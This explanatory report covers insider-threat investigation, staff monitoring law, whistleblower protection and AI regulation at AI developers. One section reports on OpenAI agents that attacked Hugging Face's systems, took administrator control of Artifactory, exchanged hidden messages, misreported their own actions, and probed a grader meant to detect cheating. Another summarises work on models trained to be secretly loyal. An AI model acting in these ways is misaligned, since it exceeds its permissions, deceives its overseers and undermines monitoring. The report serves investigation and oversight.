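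Evidence can be lost while investigators wait for permission to copy it. If cameras overwrite footage after seven days and approval to copy it takes five, investigators lose the footage unless somebody notices the incident within two days. The company can avoid this by letting the security team preserve footage immediately and requiring approval only to watch it.

### From an alarm to a person

In this invented case, network equipment blocks a transfer at 20:31 on 9 June. Since 19:42, workstation W-14 in a shared research room has sent 180 gigabytes to an outside storage service that the company doesn't use.

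The security team first preserves the records. It suspends deletion, copies the logs and footage, and disconnects W-14 from the network without switching it off, because cutting the power would erase the evidence in its memory. It doesn't question anyone yet, since a guilty person could destroy evidence or warn an accomplice.

From this point the team keeps a chain of custody, a record of who collected each piece of evidence, when and how, and who has held it since. It calculates a hash of each copy on collection, seals the original and works on a duplicate. If a defence lawyer later suggests that an investigator added a file, the team can recalculate the hash and show that the copy is unchanged. The hash cannot be used to detect changes made before collection, which is one reason to collect evidence early.

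Next, the team determines the time window. The alarm shows only when somebody noticed the transfer, so the team looks further back for the start. The storage log shows that an account read a complete 240-gigabyte checkpoint between 19:05 and 19:38, finishing four minutes before the transfer began.

The account belongs to Priya, an engineer. According to the session records, she logged in at W-14 at 18:20 with her password and security key, the read came from that session, and the session stayed open until 20:36. These records alone are not enough to accuse her.

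The badge records show that Priya left the room at 18:55 and the building four minutes later. Three other people were in the room when the copying started at 19:05. One of them, Owen, appears on camera sitting down at W-14 in footage stamped 19:09. The camera is six minutes fast, so he sat down at 19:03, two minutes before the copying started, and he stayed until the session closed. The uncorrected timestamp would have seemed to clear him. The error came to light because the same camera shows Priya leaving at 19:01, six minutes later than the door reader does, and a check against the company's time server showed that the camera was wrong.

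The team now has to establish what data left the network. The transfer was encrypted, so the network records show its size but not its contents. Given the timing, Owen very likely sent three-quarters of the checkpoint. Part of a checkpoint may still be useful to a thief, so the company should treat the checkpoint as stolen.

Priya may have been careless, or she may have left the session open for him. The team looks for messages between them and for earlier evenings when he used her session. It also searches a year of records for other transfers by anyone to the same storage service. Google found Linwei Ding's main uploads through a similar search, after an alert about a later upload.

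Before accusing Owen, the team should list the innocent explanations and the evidence it would expect to find if each were true. If malicious software copied the file while he was using W-14 for something else, traces of it should be in the workstation's memory or on its disk. If he was sending the checkpoint to a research partner, there should be a work ticket, and the partner should be able to confirm that it owns the storage account. Investigators who look only for evidence against their suspect can convince themselves that an innocent person is guilty, as the FBI did when it pursued the wrong CIA employee before finding Hanssen.

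### Taking away one source

Each source in this case supports a different part of the conclusion. The table shows what would happen if only one of them were missing.

| Missing source | Conclusion that fails | What the team could still show |
|---|---|---|
| Network records | That anything left the company | Somebody at W-14 read a whole checkpoint through Priya's account |
| Storage log | What left | W-14 sent 180 gigabytes of unknown data while Owen was sitting there |
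| Session records | That the read came from W-14 | Priya's account read the checkpoint, perhaps from her laptop at home; Owen was at a machine that sent a similar amount of data |
| Badge records | That Priya had gone, and that the camera's clock was wrong | Owen sat at W-14, apparently after the copying started |
| Camera footage | Who was at W-14 | Priya had left, and any of three people could have used her session |

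The footage shows the right man, but without the badge records, a clock error might lead the investigators to let him go. They also need the footage, because they would otherwise have three suspects, including two innocent people.

### When a search finds nothing

If the team finds no earlier transfers, whether it can report that there were none depends on how many transfers the network records would have captured.

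Suppose the team initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Owen had sent out a checkpoint before. Staged tests have shown that the records capture 95 per cent of such transfers. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that he did it anyway is

(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80) = 1.2 per cent

If the records capture only 40 per cent of transfers, the chance is still 13 per cent. If nobody has tested the records, the team doesn't know which figure to use and can conclude very little from the empty search.

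The final report on the case should therefore give the limits of each search. Others can check a statement such as "We found no other transfers in network records from the past 12 months, which captured 95 per cent of our test transfers". They can also see from it that the team knows nothing about earlier years, or about photographs Owen might have taken of a screen.

### Microsoft's missing key

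In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. A single type of log exposed the theft, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents.

The log tracked access to messages in Microsoft's email service, and only customers who paid for a premium service could see it. The State Department paid, and its security staff had written their own alert rule for the log. Normal activity could have triggered the alerts on 16 June, and the rule had given false alarms before. Staff investigated anyway and told Microsoft the same day. By then the group had had access to some mailboxes for at least a month, and it took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board recommended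 that cloud companies provide this kind of logging at no extra charge.

Microsoft at first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or taken over somebody's device. Ten days later it discovered that the group was forging login tokens, the digital passes that show a user has signed in, with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Once Microsoft blocked the forged tokens, the group almost immediately began sending deceptive emails to get back into the same mailboxes, which was good evidence that the block had worked.

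Microsoft has never established how the group got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, which ranged from an insider who stole the key when it was created to a quantum computer that could break the encryption. For each one, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, show that it couldn't happen again, and show that Microsoft would now detect it. The work was still going on nine months later.

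In September 2023, Microsoft announced that the key had most probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had no logs showing the key in such a file or leaving in one. Microsoft had only theorised that such a leak was technically possible. It admitted to the board in November that its announcement was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024.

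Microsoft also suspects that the theft is connected to a 2021 break-in by the same group, because it knows of no other intrusion by the group into its network. This is weak evidence, since Microsoft wouldn't know about an intrusion that left no records.

Even the start date of the intrusion is uncertain. Microsoft gave it as 15 May, but the board heard that it may have been earlier. The standard retention period for logs was 30 days, so a search in mid-June would reach back only to mid-May. The earliest access that Microsoft found may have been only the earliest still on record.

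### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators. Five people died. Genetic tests led the FBI to a flask kept by Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory in Maryland. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department concluded that he was responsible and closed the case in 2010.

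Entry records, an important part of the case, showed that Ivins spent far more time than usual alone at night in a high-containment suite shortly before each set of letters was posted. The Justice Department said his notebooks contained no work that would explain those hours. Ivins told investigators he went there to get away from problems at home.

The records show that Ivins had the opportunity, but none shows him growing or drying spores on those nights. Some former colleagues doubted that he could have produced enough material in the time available without anyone noticing. The lack of notebook entries is also ambiguous, because scientists don't write down everything they do, and nobody had measured how much of his work Ivins normally recorded.

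Reporters from ProPublica, McClatchy and the television programme Frontline examined more of his access records in 2011 and found that he had often worked late elsewhere in the building. If so, the change in those weeks was partly in where he worked at night, which is less suspicious than suddenly starting to work at night. Before calling someone's behaviour unusual, investigators should compare it with all of that person's movements and with those of colleagues in similar jobs.

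The genetic evidence couldn't establish whether Ivins was responsible, because well over a hundred people may have had access to material from the flask. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not definitively establish where the spores in the letters came from. The Justice Department also relied on other circumstantial evidence, so the weak entry records don't clear Ivins. A record of which equipment he used, and for how long, would have been much stronger evidence for or against him.

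### Two investigations of the Hugging Face attack

When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they left far more evidence than Ivins did, including written reasoning. Two reports published on 26 August use this evidence. OpenAI's technical report reconstructs the attack from system records and the agents' own records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents wrote and did.

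Preserved files linked the two companies' investigations. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by its agents, which at first seemed unrelated to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced three days earlier. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Together, these matches left little doubt that the agents' activity and the break-in were connected.

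OpenAI had investigated its agents twice before the attack. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to a cyber evaluation in which agents were leaving each other messages in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after Artifactory failed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They explained the outage but did not ask what else the same agents had been doing. They repaired Artifactory, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the agents' communication was.

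OpenAI could reconstruct much of the attack to the minute from its records. It reports that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. It describes many events as the "first confirmed" of their kind, so there may have been earlier ones. It also says it found no evidence that any of its other workloads ran a file the agents had tampered with, but how reassuring this is depends on whether the logs would have shown such a run.

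METR estimated how much was missing from its main evidence, which few investigations of human insiders can do. It had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had pieces missing, they estimated that they could see a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

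The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The estimates are accurate enough to establish the order of the main events, but not to establish which of two agents acted first when they acted within a few minutes of each other.

It is less certain that the records are genuine. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had enough control of the system to alter it. METR thinks they probably didn't but can't rule it out. It also found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately misreported. All the examples it found were small and obvious tests, though subtler ones would be harder to find. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Either those logs are different from the transcripts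 METR received, or the two reports disagree.

METR's investigators could not read everything themselves because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators checked samples by hand but could not rule out that the model had misled them.

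*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three kinds of information that investigators of AI agent incidents need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. METR had extensive activity logs, and it knew enough about Artifactory to explain how agents that were meant to be isolated could see each other's activity. But it couldn't run experiments on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it, which made it harder to find out whether the model would do the same again under other conditions.

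Ezell and colleagues also divide the causes of incidents into features of the system, the circumstances it was working in, and the agent's own errors. All three seem to have contributed here. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Many of its tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked.

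To trace an agent's actions to a person, a company most needs the agent's instructions. METR found that the agents' original instructions told them to use one particular weakness in a test program and nothing else, so the people who started the test had not asked for the attack. Later requests came from other agents on the message board. Many workloads had originally shared one Artifactory credential, so Artifactory's access log alone would not have reliably shown which agent did what. METR could follow a request from one agent to another only because it had both the messages and the transcripts.

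A large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. OpenAI limited METR's review to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the message boards that agents had used in training since May. METR was also not asked to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well OpenAI had investigated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry, including into how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

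## Limits on watching staff, and oversight of the watchers

METR's investigators could read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents because AI agents, unlike employees, have no legal right to privacy at work. The law limits how closely a developer may watch its staff. The people who run a monitoring system can also abuse it, and staff may need to report a danger without their employer finding out who they are.

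### What European law allows

A Romanian company had an employee, Bogdan Bărbulescu, open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. He knew the company banned personal use, but apparently nobody had told him beforehand that it might read his messages. In July 2007 it recorded everything he wrote on the account for nine days, printed a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for using company resources privately. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero", and ruled by eleven votes to six that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence.

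The court told national judges to consider six factors: whether staff had clear advance notice, how far the monitoring went, the employer's reasons, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, the consequences for the employee, and the safeguards. Lawyers usually call the fourth factor necessity. Proportionality means the intrusion as a whole must not be excessive for its purpose. Reading messages needs a stronger reason than recording who wrote to whom and when.

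One of the Romanian courts mentioned trade secrets and damage to computer systems as possible reasons for monitoring. The European Court of Human Rights considered these theoretical, because nothing suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to either risk. An AI developer has a better argument for monitoring after Linwei Ding's conviction, but it should still tie each kind of monitoring to a particular asset and to the people who can reach it.

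Secret monitoring is harder to justify, though not always unlawful. In 2009 the manager of a supermarket near Barcelona found losses of about €82,000 over five months. He told staff about new cameras at the doors but not about the hidden ones above the tills. Within ten days the hidden cameras had recorded thefts, and the supermarket dismissed 14 people. In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the workers' right to privacy. It noted that the manager had good reason to suspect serious theft by several people, the cameras covered only the till area, and only three people watched the recordings before the staff learned of them.

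The judges added that the slightest suspicion would not justify hidden cameras, and that only an overriding public or private interest could excuse failing to give notice. They held that people can expect much more privacy in a closed office than at a supermarket till. A developer that found a hidden recorder in a meeting room could therefore probably defend hiding a camera there for a week or two, but not secretly filming its offices permanently.

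These judgments bind governments, so they affect employers mainly through national courts. Employers in the EU must also follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators can enforce with fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR applies to American developers' offices in cities such as Dublin and Paris.

France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million under the GDPR, for reasons it explained in *Employee monitoring* (2024). Amazon used staff's handheld scanners to detect when they scanned items less than 1.25 seconds apart or paused for a minute or more. The CNIL considered these measurements illegal, and thought it excessive to keep all the scanner data for 31 days.

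France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, partly disagreed in December 2025. According to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of European rulings, the court found that taking the measurements was lawful, but that storing all of them for 31 days for several purposes was not. The court cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that Amazon could not show why it needed to keep each measurement for that long.

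A developer that wants to keep records of access to model weights for five years needs a specific reason, such as the long delay before companies discover some thefts. That reason doesn't justify keeping ordinary typing or browsing records, or letting managers use the access records to judge how fast somebody works.

### The patchier US rules

The United States has no general federal law on workplace privacy. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts the interception of messages but allows it with consent, which employers commonly get through a policy that new staff sign. New York requires employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring when they hire someone, but many other states have no comparable requirement.

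California is stricter. The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees of larger businesses since 2023. An employer must tell staff what data it collects and how long it keeps that data, and may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. Staff can ask to see their data and to have some of it deleted, with exceptions for security.

Regulations in force since January 2026 also require a written risk assessment for some kinds of monitoring, including software that infers a worker's reliability or behaviour from systematic observation. A detector that scores each engineer for signs of theft would probably need one. Employers that were already using such software have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. From January 2027, businesses that let software replace human judgement in decisions such as dismissal will also have to give notice and, with some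 exceptions, let people opt out.

California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its recording, which restricts microphones more than cameras. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a children's home hid a camera in an office that two employees shared, to catch whoever was viewing pornography there at night. The California Supreme Court agreed that the camera intruded on the employees' privacy but rejected their claim, largely because the home switched it on only after hours and never filmed them. Running a silent camera only between meetings has a similar legal advantage.

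### Recording the screens of everyone with access to weights

Suppose a developer proposes to record the screens of all 300 people who can read its model weights, all day, and keep the recordings for a year. The closest precedent is a €40,000 fine that the CNIL imposed on a French property company in December 2024. Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025) describes software that counted a worker as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without typing or moving the mouse. The software also took regular screenshots. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the CNIL thought this broke the GDPR's minimisation rule, under which an employer may collect only the data its purpose requires.

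A developer protecting model weights has a stronger reason to record staff than the property company, which was measuring productivity. But its recordings would also capture bank details, medical appointments and messages to family. They would add little to a good storage log, which already shows who copied which checkpoint. Recording typed commands would capture most of what the log misses while collecting far less private material.

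In a narrower version, staff could reach weights only through a separate remote desktop without email, chat or a web browser, and the company would record only that desktop. If 20 of the 300 people each used it for ten hours in a month, the company would record 200 hours, compared with 50,400 if it recorded everybody for eight hours on 21 working days.

| Test | All screens, all day | Weight-access desktop only |
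|---|---|---|
| Notice | A written policy is possible, but staff can't predict what it will capture | Written policy, and a reminder at each login |
| Extent | 50,400 hours a month, including private messages | 200 hours, with little private material |
| Reason | Mostly covers hours when nobody is using the weights | Every recorded session involves the weights |
| Less intrusive method | Storage and command logs would do most of the work | The company must show what pictures add to those logs |
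| Consequences | Managers could use recordings to judge performance | Policy limits use to security investigations |
| Safeguards | A year of recordings that security staff can browse | Two people approve each viewing; deletion after 90 days unless there is a case |

The broad version would probably fail in Europe on necessity alone. The narrow one seems defensible, but the European cases concern a messaging account, supermarket tills and warehouses, so predicting how a court would treat model weights is partly guesswork. The developer would first need a written impact assessment. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists that duty among the provisions in the property company's case. In Germany, the elected works council would also have to agree.

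In California, the broad version would have a better chance of being lawful if staff had notice and the software recorded no sound, but the company would still have to argue that a year of screen recordings of all staff was proportionate. Even where the law allows both versions, the narrow one would be better because analysts could review a useful share of 200 hours of recordings.

### What happens to monitored workers

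Most research on monitored workers concerns performance. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) combined 94 independent samples with more than 23,000 workers and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring was associated with more stress regardless of its form, but workers had better attitudes when their employer monitored openly and less invasively. In an earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, they reported that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance.

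Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached similar conclusions from 70 samples and 233 effect sizes. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress and −0.01 with performance. These correlations are small. If half of a workforce were monitored and half had above-average stress, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 55 or 56 of every 100 monitored workers had above-average stress, compared with 44 or 45 of every 100 unmonitored workers.

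Siegel and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and counterproductive work behaviour, which includes breaking rules and stealing from the employer. Monitoring may cause some of this behaviour by making staff resentful. Companies with more misconduct may also monitor more, and a correlation can't separate the two explanations.

Some monitoring is associated with better work. In *The Invisible Eye*, Bhave found that call quality was better when less time passed between checks of an employee's performance. But a call centre can measure the quality of work every few minutes and coach staff on it, which is much harder in AI research.

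These studies can't show whether monitoring prevents the theft of model weights, because they measure common outcomes such as stress and output, and a serious theft may happen once in several years or never. Staff who chose a job with searches and locked rooms may also react differently from office workers who find new monitoring software on their laptops. The results are more useful for choosing between two systems that protect the weights equally well. The more open and less invasive system will probably damage goodwill less, and developers rely on that goodwill for staff to report concerns about colleagues.

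### Leakers and whistleblowers

The five people who described OpenAI's security practices to Reuters may have broken their confidentiality agreements, but they also told the public about weaknesses that could affect it. A search for leakers would find them the same way it would find someone selling secrets.

AI companies search for leakers. Meta said in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information. According to The Information, a technology news site, OpenAI's security staff have used a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents, Slack messages and email. They give it a news article, and it suggests which files or channels contained the leaked information and who could open them.

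People can disagree about what counts as a leak. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for alleged leaking. He said he had sent a document of safety ideas to three outside researchers for comment, and that this was the leak in question. He had earlier sent board members a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI denied that his warnings led to his dismissal. An audit record could show that he sent the document, but not why the company dismissed him.

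Linking records of staff activity makes theft much easier to investigate, but it also greatly weakens anonymity. Suppose 60 people opened a safety report, and five people looked up the attorney general's address that week. If only one person did both, a single search of the linked records identifies the likely whistleblower.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest AI models from retaliating against some employees who report safety concerns. It protects those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal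 channel, update the employee who made the report monthly, and report to directors every quarter. A director or officer accused in a report does not receive it.

SB 53 covers only some jobs, so it may not protect a data-centre engineer who discovers that someone has switched off logging, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of law. SB 53 also doesn't cover contractors or protect disclosures to journalists. Federal law gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

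An anonymous channel also needs technical protection from the company's own logs. If staff have to log in to the reporting form from a work laptop, the login, network and screen records can all reveal who used it. An outside firm should host the form, and staff should be able to open it on their own phones. On company devices, the monitoring software should exclude the form and known regulators' addresses from routine inspection and should not record visits to them.

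An insider could use an uninspected reporting channel to smuggle data out. Limiting each report to 20 megabytes would make the channel impractical for stealing weights, since a two-terabyte model would need 100,000 reports. A stolen training method would still fit, so only reports to fixed recipients with a duty of confidentiality should be exempt from inspection. A recipient could still leak the method, but inspecting every report would defeat the purpose of the channel.

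The company should also require a lawyer from outside the security team and the affected department to decide whether a leak might be a legally protected disclosure before anyone searches for its source. If it might be, nobody should try to use the logs to identify the person who made it. The company can still investigate what the disclosure alleges.

### Abuse by the people who hold the records

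In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, told Senator Charles Grassley that 12 cases of staff deliberately misusing the agency's surveillance systems had been confirmed since the start of 2003. Several had spied on partners or former partners. On his first day with access, one man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. He later said he had wanted to practise. An audit found the searches four days after he made them.

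Another employee targeted the phone numbers of nine foreign women between 1998 and 2003. The NSA learned of it only after a woman he was involved with told someone she suspected he was listening to her calls. Other cases emerged when employees confessed, so the count of 12 is a minimum. The difference between detection after four days and after about five years is a strong argument for reviewing custodians' searches routinely instead of waiting for complaints.

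In December 2022 ByteDance, which then owned TikTok worldwide, admitted that employees on an internal audit team had obtained the IP addresses of two journalists who used the app. The employees wanted to find out whether the journalists had been near staff suspected of leaking. A company might otherwise trust such a team to watch its security staff.

Custodians should need an open case number before searching for a named person, and a second person's approval before reading messages or watching recordings. The company already needs separate administrators for its logs. Someone outside both the security and audit teams should review a random sample of custodians' searches and every search for a journalist, a trade-union representative or a known whistleblower.

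Shared accounts make such reviews nearly worthless. At Amazon's French warehouses, the CNIL found that several people used the camera software through one account with a weak password. Amazon did not contest this, according to PPC Land.

### When leaders are the insiders

Managers can watch the custodians, but the most senior managers can change the rules. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could help a company's leaders seize power illegally, even over a democratic government. At present, a leader would need help from many people, some of whom may refuse or warn others. AI systems that can replace those people would remove that obstacle.

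"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" describes two ways the head of an AI company might seize power. A leader could have a model trained to be secretly loyal to them, so that it passes its tests and stays loyal when an army or government later uses it. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them for strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons development. The paper recommends rules against such misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and wider sharing of advanced capabilities.

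The full scenario assumes AI far more capable and widely trusted than today's, and boards, courts and competitors might intervene first. Smaller abuses are possible with much less capable and less trusted AI. For example, a chief executive could ask an unreleased model to search staff messages for critics, and the security chief who could see that request usually reports to the chief executive. At least some of those who read the logs therefore need to be people whom leaders can't dismiss, and the logs should cover leaders' own use of helpful-only models.

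Internal audit is one candidate for overseeing the monitoring team, because it normally reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares in-house auditors, outside firms and a mix of the two led by an in-house chief audit executive. It considers in-house auditors better for security and outside firms more independent, and adds that real independence may be difficult in a fast-moving company led by its founder. The ByteDance case is another reason not to rely on an internal team alone.

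Outside readers add a risk of leaks. If each had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking something in a year, independently of the others, six readers would add about a 3 per cent annual chance of a leak. They would also attract foreign intelligence services, which might find an audit firm easier to penetrate than the developer.

The damage a leak could do depends on what the readers can see. They never need the weights, and can do much of their work with records of who used which model, when and for how long. For a smaller number of sessions, they also need the prompts and answers. Gomez and colleagues list tiered access, clean rooms and limits on time and volume as ways to manage the risk. For example, an outside reader might be allowed to open at most 50 sessions a day, in a room at the developer's office, with no phone and no way to copy text. The developer's security team would log what the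 reader opened.

With these limits, it is probably worth the risk to let outside readers see leaders' sessions, permission changes and orders to switch off logging. Giving them every researcher's prompts as well would expose far more secrets and do little more to restrain leaders. A company that cannot yet provide a secure room could start by sharing only the access records.

Leaders might also keep their activity out of the logs that outsiders receive. The readers can check for this by comparing the logs with the data centre's own measurements of computing use. If chips ran internal models for a total of 100,000 hours in a week and the logged sessions account for only 96,000, someone needs to explain the other 4,000. Faults and routine tests may explain the gap, but the readers should be able to confirm that without asking the leaders.

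Outside reviewers can't do much if the company decides what they may examine, as OpenAI did with METR. Those who read the logs should have a contract with the board that lets them choose their own samples, and the chief executive should not be able to end it. They also need permission to go to a regulator if the board ignores them. SB 53 protects only employees from retaliation, so the contract has to protect outside reviewers.

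## What rules require and what AI developers disclose

AI laws mostly require developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. Developers still decide which staff actions to log, who reads the logs and how long to keep them. US nuclear plants, by contrast, must run an insider mitigation programme. Mint's *AI national security threat* quotes Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, who said the technology sector has far fewer federal safeguards than other industries. She is right about insider monitoring. Her group also wants more scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies, but that would be a poor substitute for monitoring access, since insiders such as Hanssen, Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira were all US citizens.

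### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration by people inside or outside the company.

Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a short paragraph about limiting access might be enough. But the company must follow what it publishes and may not make materially false statements about doing so. A promise to log every read of the weights therefore carries more legal risk than a promise to "monitor access appropriately", which gives companies a reason to stay vague.

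Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that catches an engineer copying a checkpoint may not have to report it. The deadline runs from discovery, so it never starts if a company doesn't look for theft. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

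New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe its text as substantially identical to SB 53's, including the provisions on internal use. However, the RAISE Act's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, much shorter than SB 53's.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cyber security, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. According to Delaney and colleagues, the Act does not specify whether it covers models used only inside the company.

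A company can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that it complies with the AI Act. The Code defines "use" to include the developer's own use. Signatories have to describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. Appendix 4.4 requires them to protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves to outside systems or sabotage the company's work, and to run background checks on people who can reach unreleased weights. Appendix 4.2 also requires alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage, which is the closest any of these rules comes to a duty to monitor staff.

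Signatories have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on severity. They have five days to report a serious security breach, including theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt. In the invented case where Owen sent out most of a checkpoint on 9 June, a signatory would have to tell the AI Office by 14 June, but California authorities might never learn of it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance another way.

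### Illinois and the federal government

Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028 under SB 315, according to *United States*, a summary of the emerging rules by Tam, a lawyer. The audits could help with the problem of vague promises, but only if auditors examine the monitoring itself. A company that promised little will pass easily if they check only whether it has followed its own framework.

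The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a framework under which developers can give the government early access to powerful models. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework and it was unclear which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, calls for internal controls and outside auditors but is also voluntary.

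| Rule | Must the developer monitor staff? | Must it describe its security? | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Not specifically | Yes, in a published framework | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Not specifically | Yes, much as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Only as part of "adequate" cyber security | Yes, to regulators | Without undue delay |
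| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Partly, through alerts on copied weights | Yes, to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days; 5 for stolen weights |
| US executive order and accord | No | No | None |

The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before their release. Developers would have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The reviews would examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, so they would reveal little about which employees can use it.

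Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, is more relevant to audit records. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it to expand incident reporting. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would override only state laws that are less strict, so New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal one were longer. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

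### NIST's draft on AI data centres

NIST SP 800-239, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson, is voluntary guidance. NIST published it on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building and the staff to a related project, so a developer could follow it closely and still have no camera on its racks.

Guo and Tomlinson divide the environment into zones for computing, storage, access and management. Requests to a model enter through a gateway, usually in the access zone, where the operator logs both the requests and the model's answers. Large datasets enter and leave through separate transfer machines, which also need monitoring and logging, and high-security centres can limit the transfer speed. A security team in the management zone looks for unusual patterns in all this activity, including in how programs communicate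 with one another.

The draft also calls for a person to give final approval before critical actions, such as deploying a new model. This is weaker than dual authorisation, because an insider with approval authority could act alone.

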